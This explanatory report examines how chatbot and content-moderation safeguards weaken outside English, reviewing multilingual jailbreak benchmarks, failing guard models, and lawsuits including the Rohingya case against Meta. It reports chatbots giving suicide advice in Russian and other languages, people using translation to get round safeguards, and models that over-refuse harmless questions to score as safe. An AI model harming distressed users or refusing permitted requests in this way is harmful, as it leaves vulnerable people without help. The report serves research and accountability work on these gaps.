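# Weaker AI safeguards in some languages: consumer protection, discrimination and liability

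## Safeguards, languages and the three kinds of legal claim

A safety gap between languages is a difference in how well a product's safeguards work from one language to another. Companies sell AI chatbots and social platforms in dozens of languages, but they build and test the safeguards mostly in English, and people who write in other languages often get weaker protection from the same product. The vendor is the company that offers the product to users, whether or not it built the underlying AI model, and its liability for the gap is unsettled. No body of law deals specifically with this problem, so a claimant has to rely on the law on injuries, honest trading or discrimination, each of which requires different proof.

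### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that keeps a product from harming its users. A chatbot's safeguards come in layers, the innermost of which is safety training. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, its developers train it further on which answers are acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does this by rewarding the model for appropriate answers, using a standard based partly on human feedback and partly on data that the company creates. It also gives Claude a "system prompt", written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, with guidance on sensitive subjects.

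Classifiers are smaller AI models that run alongside the main model and scan conversations. A classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers is called a guard model. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes automatic blocking of this kind, which is stricter for minors and for people who have not logged in. It also describes human review. When OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team reads the conversation and can ban the account or call the police. Other safeguards include warnings and, on social platforms, content moderation, which means finding and acting on posts that break the law or the platform's rules.

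The most important safeguard in what follows is the crisis referral, a message that points a suicidal user to a helpline. Companies build it in different ways. OpenAI trained ChatGPT itself to name the 988 line in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that Claude may mention helplines in its answers, but a separate detection system displays the banner with crisis resources. The system chooses those resources by the user's location. The banner can also lead to the nonprofit Koko's safety-plan tool, which is available in nine languages, including Spanish but not Latvian.

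So a referral can fail in Latvian for several unrelated reasons. The model may answer without mentioning help, the classifier may not recognise distress in a Latvian sentence, or the user may reach a tool in a language they can't read. The user sees only that no help came, and a published test score may not show the cause, because it may cover only the model and not the whole product. Anthropic, for example, ran its published suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

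### Why safeguards weaken outside English

The most obvious cause of weaker safeguards is a shortage of digital text in some languages. W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys web technology, found English on 49.5% of the websites whose language it could identify, and Spanish on 6.0%. Latvian was on 0.1%, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Latvian as content language broken down by web hosting providers* (2026). A language with little digital text for training and testing AI is called a low-resource language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resources available for a language reflect who has had computers, research money and political freedom to use it, rather than how many people speak it.

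Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test as a percentage of that model's English score. The strongest model listed, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, and even the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. Latvian is not among the languages listed. These figures measure knowledge and not safety, but they make it hard to argue that a leading model behaves less safely in Spanish because it doesn't understand Spanish.

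The remaining causes lie in the safety work itself. Peppin and colleagues found that the data for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, are almost entirely English, and that most training on human preferences has concentrated on English, Chinese and a few other dominant languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and identified much the same causes: uneven training text, too little preference data from native speakers, and safety training that transfers poorly between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers measured the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusal of a harmful request. In most combinations of model and language, less than a tenth of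 the English signal remained. They infer that the models recognize what a harmful prompt is about but fail to connect it to the process that produces a refusal. The study has no data on Spanish or Latvian, so its figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

Testing has the same bias. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main language technology conferences. English-only safety papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and about half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they had studied English. Commercial practice was not much better. Of 24 highly ranked models whose makers had published a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

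Good tests need native speakers, but few are involved. Peppin and colleagues note that a handful of people often produce most of the annotations for a given language. If developers translate English tests instead, a harmful prompt can lose its harmful meaning, and a harmless answer then doesn't show that the model is safe. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes filters that developers designed in English and validated on well-resourced languages, while people in the Global South mix languages such as Hindi and English when they write. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, systematic safety testing is not yet possible for most low-resource languages.

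Developers can narrow the gap. When the developers of Aya 101, an open model covering 101 languages, trained it to imitate the safe answers of a "teacher" model, harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78 to 89%, as judged by human experts. Peppin and colleagues, who work at the company behind Aya, call the method relatively straightforward. A vendor that could have narrowed a gap at modest cost is in a worse legal position than one that could not.

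### Advertised, answered and unsupported languages

A product can stand in different relations to a language, and a court or regulator may well care which one it is.

The vendor may offer the product in the language. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists nearly sixty supported languages, including Spanish, Latvian, Amharic and Somali. Because the list appears in instructions for changing the display language, OpenAI could argue that it promises only menus in Latvian. A Latvian user could reply that an ordinary person reads "supports" as covering the whole product. OpenAI describes its models as "optimized for English" in a help page for software developers, but few buyers of a chatbot subscription will have read it. Advertising in Latvian would be stronger evidence than a settings list, because the vendor would then be seeking Latvian customers.

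The product may also answer in a language that the vendor doesn't list. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists ten display languages, including Spanish but not Latvian, and adds that users can chat with Claude "in any language". The vendor knows that Latvian speakers can use the product and has told them so, though it hasn't singled them out. That makes their use easy to foresee in an injury claim. In a claim about misleading statements, the parties could argue over the words "any language" themselves.

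Last, the vendor or model developer may declare a language unsupported. Meta's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), the technical description of a model that other companies can build into their products, lists twelve supported languages and puts use in any other out of scope. The list includes Spanish but not Latvian. Meta nevertheless trained the model on text in 200 languages and allows developers to adapt it to more of them, provided they take responsibility for doing so safely. It also tells developers to add guard models and run their own safety tests. A firm that sells a Latvian chatbot built on Llama 4 will therefore struggle to blame Meta. But the firm's customers have probably never seen the document, and a disclaimer that never reaches users is weak evidence that they accepted a risk.

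Many products fit none of these descriptions neatly because, as Peppin and colleagues observe, it is not standard practice for developers to list the languages they support. Their example is the French developer Mistral, which claimed to support only a handful of languages in models that people used in many more.

### The standing example

This section compares the laws by applying them to the same hypothetical case, in which all the figures are invented. A vendor markets a chatbot in English, Spanish and Latvian. Posing as a user with suicidal thoughts, a tester sends it 100 messages in each language, with the same meaning across languages, and counts how often the chatbot refers the user to a crisis line.

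| Language | Referrals in 100 tests | Missed referrals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 5 |
| Spanish | 70 | 30 |
| Latvian | 70 | 30 |

The vendor has not told users about the difference. The example leaves open whether the vendor knew about it, because only some of the claims depend on that knowledge.

The 25-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tests are independent of one another, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points. Spanish and Latvian users get about three quarters as many referrals as English users, and they go without one six times as often. The second comparison makes the difference look larger, so lawyers on opposite sides will choose different figures.

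The scores for Spanish and Latvian are deliberately the same. Spanish has plenty of text, reviewers and test material, far more than Latvian, so an excuse that might work for Latvian is much weaker for Spanish.

### Liability for injury

Suppose a Latvian user in crisis gets no referral, attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. The user can try to sue for negligence or under product liability law. For negligence, the user must show that the vendor owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others), that it failed to take those steps, and that the failure caused the harm. For product liability, the user must show that the product itself was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or if a missing warning makes it unsafe. Strict product liability requires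 no proof of carelessness, but American courts often judge designs and warnings by what was reasonable, which makes the two claims similar.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part. In the invented figures, 30 Latvian referrals were missed. If every message that fails in English would also fail in Latvian, 5 of those would have been missed in English too, and the other 25, or 83%, are due to the language. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities could therefore accept that this user would have got a referral in English. It would still have to decide whether the user would have called the helpline and whether the call would have prevented the attempt, and neither can be established by testing the chatbot.

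An injured user does not have to compare languages, because a chatbot that missed 30 referrals in 100 in every language might be defective in all of them. The English score is still useful evidence, since it shows that the vendor knew how to do better.

The injured person, or the family after a death, normally brings this claim. People have already filed such suits over chatbots and mental health. OpenAI has reported that a court coordinated some of them, all involving ChatGPT, into a single proceeding in California.

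### Consumer protection

Consumer law compares the product with what the vendor said about it. A misleading practice is a statement or omission by a trader that is likely to give an ordinary consumer a false impression about something important to their decision, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise make. American law calls this deception. Many laws also forbid unfair practices, which can include exposing people to a serious risk they can't reasonably avoid, even if nobody told them anything false.

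A regulator can usually act before anyone is injured. If the vendor in the example advertised in Latvian that its chatbot "always points people in crisis to help", the Latvian score of 70 in 100 would be strong evidence for the regulator's case. The English score of 95 might also help, since it too falls short of "always". If the advertisements never mentioned safety, the regulator would have the harder task of arguing that silence about the gap was misleading. Clear disclosure in Latvian could defeat a claim of deception without making the chatbot any safer.

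Regulators can typically order changes and, under many laws, seek fines. Consumers can often sue too, either alone or through a class action or consumer association, but an individual who wants money generally has to show a loss, such as the price of a subscription they would not otherwise have bought.

### Discrimination

A discrimination claim depends on the comparison between languages. The claimant needs a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as ethnic origin for which the law forbids treating people worse, and must show that people with that trait fare worse than others in a comparable position. A vendor that weakened its safeguards because of its users' origin would discriminate directly. A claim of indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in American law, is more likely. It arises when a neutral practice, such as testing safeguards only in English, puts a protected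 group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The claimant must also find a law that covers the service, and many discrimination laws apply only to employment, housing or other named fields.

Many discrimination laws don't list language as a protected characteristic, so the claimant has to connect it with ethnic or national origin. That connection is fairly close for Latvian. It is harder to show for Spanish, because Spanish speakers belong to many nations and ethnic groups, and the vendor will argue that they don't form an ethnic or national group. However, weaker safeguards are easier to justify in Latvian than in Spanish. The vendor can claim with some plausibility that Latvian text and reviewers are in short supply, but can hardly claim this for Spanish.

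An affected user can bring the claim, and in some countries so can an equality body or an association that represents the group. An organisation has a practical advantage because it can compare languages. Someone who chats only in Latvian sees one missing referral and cannot tell what an English speaker would have received. An association can run the hundred tests in each language, and a regulator with the necessary powers can demand the vendor's own tests.

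## How far chatbot safeguards differ between languages

The usual way to measure a safety gap is to send a chatbot the same harmful requests in several languages and count the unsafe answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an official test of this kind with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. A claimant would probably cite it early, because public bodies ran it and people who know each language judged the answers.

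### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, using over 6,000 translated prompts. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. A full set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Answers counted as acceptable if they were relevant and didn't enable harm.

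On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

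Some failures don't show up in a safety score. One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and one answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English. Such answers can be scored as acceptable, but they are useless to someone who doesn't read English.

The exercise is stronger evidence that gaps between languages exist than that any particular vendor's model has one. The partners published the results under the names "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't match the scores to Mistral or Google. They ran most tests only once, with few annotators per language, and tested the models without the filters that a finished chatbot may have. None of the five categories covers suicide or self-harm, so the results don't show how often a chatbot refers people to a helpline.

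### Models that are weaker in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test on commercial models. They used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They sent every prompt ten times in each language to 61 model configurations, which produced 1.9 million answers. The configurations come from only 16 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, run with different settings for how random their answers are.

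The study that introduced MultiJail found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). Zhang and colleagues later used the same prompts and found no uniform pattern. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

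Those 22 come from only three companies and comprise all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's. Counting by underlying model gives 6 out of 16, almost the same proportion. The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. DeepSeek's model failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, so its weakness in English matters much less in practice.

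Grok's English failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points above its rate in every low-resource language after the researchers corrected for answers that suggested it hadn't understood the request. Incomprehension could have kept Grok from complying with Bengali requests, but they found signs of it in only 2.2% of answers. A second prompt set, XSafety, gives some evidence that the pattern doesn't arise just because prompts written in English work best in English. Of the 53 configurations tested on it, 22 were again weakest in English, although eight OpenAI configurations joined this group and eight Grok configurations left it. Whether a product looks weaker in English can therefore depend on which questions the tester asks.

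To separate the effects of the model, the language and the prompt, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the AI model takes the place of the pupil:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's general resistance to harmful requests, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of refusing the request in English, γ is the added difficulty of refusing requests in the other language overall, and τ is the added difficulty specific to that request in that language. α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

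δ is the most interesting term for a legal claim because it measures a model's own weakness in a language, after allowing for difficulties that all the models share. A high τ may instead come from a faulty test, such as the MultiJail prompt in which the translator turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Such errors explain some extreme cases but not the general pattern, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

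English users are therefore not always safer, even with large commercial chatbots. To show that a product protects Latvian users less well, a claimant needs results for that product. General research and proof that the product answers in Latvian aren't enough. Nor do Grok's results in Bengali help a vendor whose chatbot does worse in Javanese.

The gap is even smaller in newer models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 670 English prompts and for the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. These figures understate the gap because English prompts make up a quarter of the full set. Gemini must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages, which is 0.16 below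 its English score.

A perfect score in every language is good evidence in a vendor's favor, but it also means the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference between languages. A company that builds its chatbot on a cheaper or older model can't rely on the best models' results.

### A small test and what chance can explain

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text, leaving 75 per language, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, and that inability wasn't evidence of a working safeguard.

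| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Tagalog | 5 |

None of the 75 English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the five other languages combined. If language made no difference and the 35 unsafe answers fell at random among all 450, the probability that none would be in English is 375/450 × 374/449 × … × 341/416, or about 0.0013 (1 in 770).

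This calculation wrongly treats the answers as independent, because the same 75 requests were used in every language. Comparing the answer to each request with the answer to its translation avoids this problem. Eight requests drew a safe answer in English but an unsafe one in Swahili, and none did the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all eight going against Swahili would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, so chance remains an unlikely explanation.

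The low probability of a chance result (0.0013) doesn't rule out measurement error. A small AI classifier labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked them. If the classifier mistakes clumsy Yoruba for harmful Yoruba, it will do so consistently, which could produce an equally low probability. Software also translated the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, and Gaikwad tested it without the guard models and other protections that a vendor can add. The result shows that a gap can exist in a model that companies are free to build on, but it provides almost no evidence about commercial products such as ChatGPT or Claude.

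The whole test took about two hours on a consumer computer, which may matter more in court than its result. A vendor would struggle to argue that even a first check in each language it advertises was too expensive. Researchers have also reported since 2023 that some people deliberately use translation to get round safeguards, so a vendor can hardly call the weakness unforeseeable.

### Grading answers in many languages

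When a study has thousands of chatbot answers in ten languages, researchers usually have another AI model judge whether each one is safe. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), found that models are typically safer in English. Of the studies it covered, 26 relied on automated grading alone and only four on people alone, so much of the evidence depends on graders that may also perform worse in some languages.

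The joint exercise measured this problem directly by having both people and the AI model grade the same answers. In six of the ten languages, human and automated grades differed on more than 5% of the answers. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi.

The figures for Japanese and Telugu are at least as large as the safety gaps the exercise was meant to measure. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using the human grade when grades conflicted, a correction that isn't available to studies without human graders.

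The automated grader's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations but explained what the test would need, and only the human grader objected. Such errors make a chatbot look safer than it is. If they are more common in Japanese than in English, they also make the gap between the two languages look smaller than it is.

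After this experience, the network used two automated graders instead of one, along with human annotation, in a later test of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The testers also translated the grading instructions into the language of each task to see what difference it made.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence than most that their automated grading is reliable. Two human evaluators agreed with the grader, GPT-5.2, on 93.2% and 96.6% of a sample of 300 answers. But the sample included only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators had native speakers' help in just three languages and used Google Translate for the others. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet also raised the measured failure rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. If a lawyer quotes a single failure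 rate, opposing lawyers are therefore likely to question the choice of grader.

Most of these tests also give a model a better score for declining harmful requests, so a model that declines too much can look very safe. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark on which Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to reject harmless questions. A bare refusal is a failure when the user is in crisis, yet a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all in Latvian could get full marks on a refusal test without ever mentioning a helpline. An expert testing the chatbot in the standing example would therefore have to count referrals directly.

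### Guard models

Guard models, which run beside a chatbot and filter harmful content, can have much larger language gaps than chatbots, so a vendor that points to its guard model may not have answered evidence that its chatbot is weak. Mustafa and Wu report results from a Singaporean benchmark that uses the F1 score, which is high only when a filter catches most harmful content and raises few false alarms. WildGuard, an open guard model, scored 78.89% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's commercial filter, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese.

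A score near zero means that the filter was practically useless for the Chinese messages in that test. Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages, so scarce data would be a weak excuse. A chatbot with Amazon's filter may still be safe in Chinese, because the underlying model may refuse harmful requests. But a vendor can't treat buying a guard model as proof of reasonable care in every language.

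*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared how well five open moderation systems and native speakers of eleven languages could tell hateful messages from harmless ones that use similar words. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but others can rerun the tests because the test sets are public.

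### Persian

Several groups have tested chatbots in Persian, also called Farsi, in different ways. The language has more than 60 million native speakers but few resources for language technology. In the joint exercise, Canada's AI safety institute examined 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers. In 21 pairs, or about 4%, only the English answer was acceptable. In six, both were equally unacceptable.

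The answers often differed in their details. One prompt asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The English answer advised the user to avoid contact and tell the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar but recommended talking to the neighbour directly, which could get someone hurt. The automated grader missed such dangerous details. The 4% is a rough estimate because the institute relied on one evaluator. The prompts were also in formal Farsi, while many people chat informally.

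The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also found differences between Persian and English in the best-known commercial chatbots. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and all four were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian (ADL, 2026). One prompt asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini consistently called the word antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy.

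ADL's *Lost in Translation* distinguishes gaps in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common derogatory adjective, so a model that learns from ordinary Persian text may not comment on it. The ADL used a Western framework to identify antisemitism, and a vendor could argue that the judgment depends partly on culture. That argument is weaker for gaps in knowledge. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, while its Persian answers contained none. Some Persian answers discussed the war as hypothetical while it was going on.

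The ADL's examples are persuasive evidence that chatbot safeguards differ between the two languages it tested, but much weaker evidence of how often, so a claimant would have trouble quantifying the difference. The ADL compared the content of the answers but gave no failure rates. It reported 800 answers, although its stated design (eight prompts, each put ten times to four chatbots in two languages) would produce only 640. The researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20.

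Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open AI tools, looked at guard models instead. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a test with 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbot models answered them, and three guard models judged the answers against a safety policy. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee work, scored the answers separately. The guard model FlowJudge used the same scale as the researcher, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe):

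| Model that answered | Human score, English | Human score, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The scores here from the guard model FlowJudge are those it gave with the policy in English. The researcher rated the Farsi answers lower than the English ones for all three models, with the largest drop for Mistral Small. FlowJudge also rated the Farsi answers lower for Gemini, but it rated them higher for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A vendor that used FlowJudge to monitor a product built on either of those two models could sincerely believe that its Farsi users were better protected than its English users.

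When the researchers replaced the English policy with a Farsi one that meant the same, another guard model, Glider, changed its score for the same answer by at least two points in 36 to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot model. They ran Glider only once, so some of these changes may be random variation.

The asylum questions also show why a general safety test can miss serious harm. Advising a political refugee to contact their embassy can lead to persecution or arrest, even though the advice sounds harmless. The test they come from has only 30 questions per language and one human evaluator, so its exact scores deserve little weight. It better supports the conclusion that a vendor needs people who know the language and the users' circumstances.

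### Reported injuries outside English

People have reportedly been harmed after using chatbots in other languages. The best-known report, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), describes a young Belgian who had become extremely anxious about the environment and killed himself after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, he was a father of two in his thirties, and an American start-up had created the chatbot with the open model GPT-J. His widow said she was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

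Other users' experience with the same product suggests that its safeguards were poor in general. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, an online post about the Flemish press coverage, says that De Standaard tried the technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide. In an English-language report carried by Zeus News, journalists who tried the app said they got information about suicide methods with very little prompting. If the chatbot failed so easily for everyone, the man's language may have made no difference.

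The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* describes a more recent case, that of Viktoria, a young Ukrainian in Poland who talked to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day in the summer of 2025. It gave her advice about suicide. She did not act on it and later received medical help. OpenAI called her messages "heartbreaking" and said that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The case shows that ChatGPT failed seriously in Russian, but not that it would have done better in English. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) records a similar failure in Britain, where a 16-year-old in Hampshire died by suicide.

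Some failures that look like language gaps have other causes. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots its researchers tested gave American emergency numbers unless the user stated a location. Even with a location, only just over half gave the right number. A chatbot that assumes the wrong country could therefore give a useless referral to someone in Riga, whether they write in Latvian or English.

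Nobody has traced any of these injuries to a safety gap. To do so, an expert would need the full conversation and access to the version of the chatbot the person used. The expert could then repeat the conversation in both languages and compare the answers. This test would have to be run more than once, because Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers to the same prompt vary more in low-resource languages than in English. The vendor's records might also show whether a classifier detected the danger and what the product did next.

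## Lawsuits over Facebook's moderation in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known lawsuits over weak safeguards in local languages concern content moderation on Facebook. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in California, and two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal organisation sued it in Nairobi. Neither court has decided whether Meta's moderation of content in the local languages was inadequate. The American claim failed for other reasons, and the Kenyan claim has not yet had a full hearing.

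### Facebook in Burmese

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011. Meta arranged for telecommunications companies to preinstall it on the phones they sold, which gave tens of millions of people access. The refugees' complaint, as summarised in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), alleges that users could post in Burmese but could report dangerous posts only through an English interface, and that Meta had too few moderators competent to monitor the country.

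Reuters reported in August 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By June 2018 there were about 60 reviewers for Myanmar, which then had some 18 million Facebook users, and by November there were about 100. The last 40 or so joined roughly a year after the army's campaign of August 2017, which drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook's translation tool didn't make up for the shortage. Reuters found that it had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow, which would have given a reviewer relying on the translation no reason to remove the post.

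A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not say how much of the violence was due to Facebook, but called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

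Facebook also commissioned a report from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, the report concluded that the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook publicly agreed. That is strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't connect any particular attack to a particular post.

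### The two-year limit

In 2021 a refugee known in court as Jane Doe 1 sued Meta on behalf of a proposed class of Rohingya, seeking at least $150 billion for negligence and strict product liability. She had fled Myanmar after her father was detained in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Meta moved the case from a state court to a federal one, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because the refugees had missed a two-year time limit. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so they couldn't amend the complaint and try again.

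Under many laws, the time limit for suing starts only when the victim could reasonably have discovered the claim. Even a generous version of that rule would have done little for the refugees, because they sued about three years after the commissioned report came out. The rule could matter more for a chatbot user, who may not learn of a safety gap between languages until someone publishes a comparison. But a court might still start the time limit at the injury, since an injury claim doesn't depend on comparing languages.

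### Section 230

The refugees appealed, and on 28 April 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 forbids courts to treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. When the case was new, the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Doe v. Meta and the Future of the Communications Decency Act* had predicted that the refugees' attempts to get around Section 230 would probably fail.

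Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, applied a three-part test. Section 230 protects a company if it provides an interactive computer service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if the information came from someone else. Nobody disputed the first part. For the second, the judges looked at what the alleged duty would require Meta to do, regardless of how the claim was labeled.

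The refugees argued that Facebook was a defective product because its likes, comments and shares rewarded people for extreme posts, its algorithm spread those posts further, and users couldn't report them in Burmese. The court held that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing, and that a demand for more screening and moderation is at the core of what Section 230 covers. So a claimant in the Ninth Circuit can't overcome Section 230 just by proving that a platform had too few Burmese-speaking moderators.

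For the third part, the judges decided that Meta had not made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful about the posts. Meta had given users something like a blank text box, and its algorithm boosted whatever attracted engagement. The refugees had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts. The algorithm's neutrality therefore helped Meta, even though a neutral algorithm is more dangerous in a country where few moderators can read what it spreads.

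The claim about the English-only reporting tool comes closest to addressing a safety gap between languages. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit had held that a claim about a faulty reporting system can proceed despite Section 230 if the duty behind it doesn't treat the company as a publisher, even if better reporting might lead the company to moderate more. A claim over the lack of a Burmese reporting form might qualify, since Meta could have provided one without removing any posts. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the English-only tool just once in their opening brief and didn't defend the theory in their reply, so Nelson held that they had forfeited it, which leaves it open to other claimants.

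The refugees also argued that the court should apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. The judges accepted that Myanmar has a real interest in protecting its people, but found too little evidence of that interest in its law. Myanmar has not codified its law on injuries, and the refugees' expert found no Myanmar case about a social media company. A claimant from a country with detailed rules on digital products could answer this objection better. But such rules might still not be enough, because Nelson argued in a separate opinion that a state's rules on choosing between laws can never displace a federal statute. The full panel did not decide that point.

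### The chances of a different ruling

All three judges thought their own court had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would protect a platform's decisions to publish, change or remove a post, but not its recommendations, which she regards as the platform's own message. She relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which another appeals court allowed a mother to sue over her ten-year-old daughter's death. TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos of a self-asphyxiation challenge to the girl.

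In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman (2026) disagrees with this distinction because publishers have always promoted some material over the rest. Goldman also points out that the panel never said whether the two-year limit barred the claims. Even if the Ninth Circuit narrowed Section 230, the refugees would still have to overturn the original dismissal, so their case is a poor way to seek compensation, though it might change the law.

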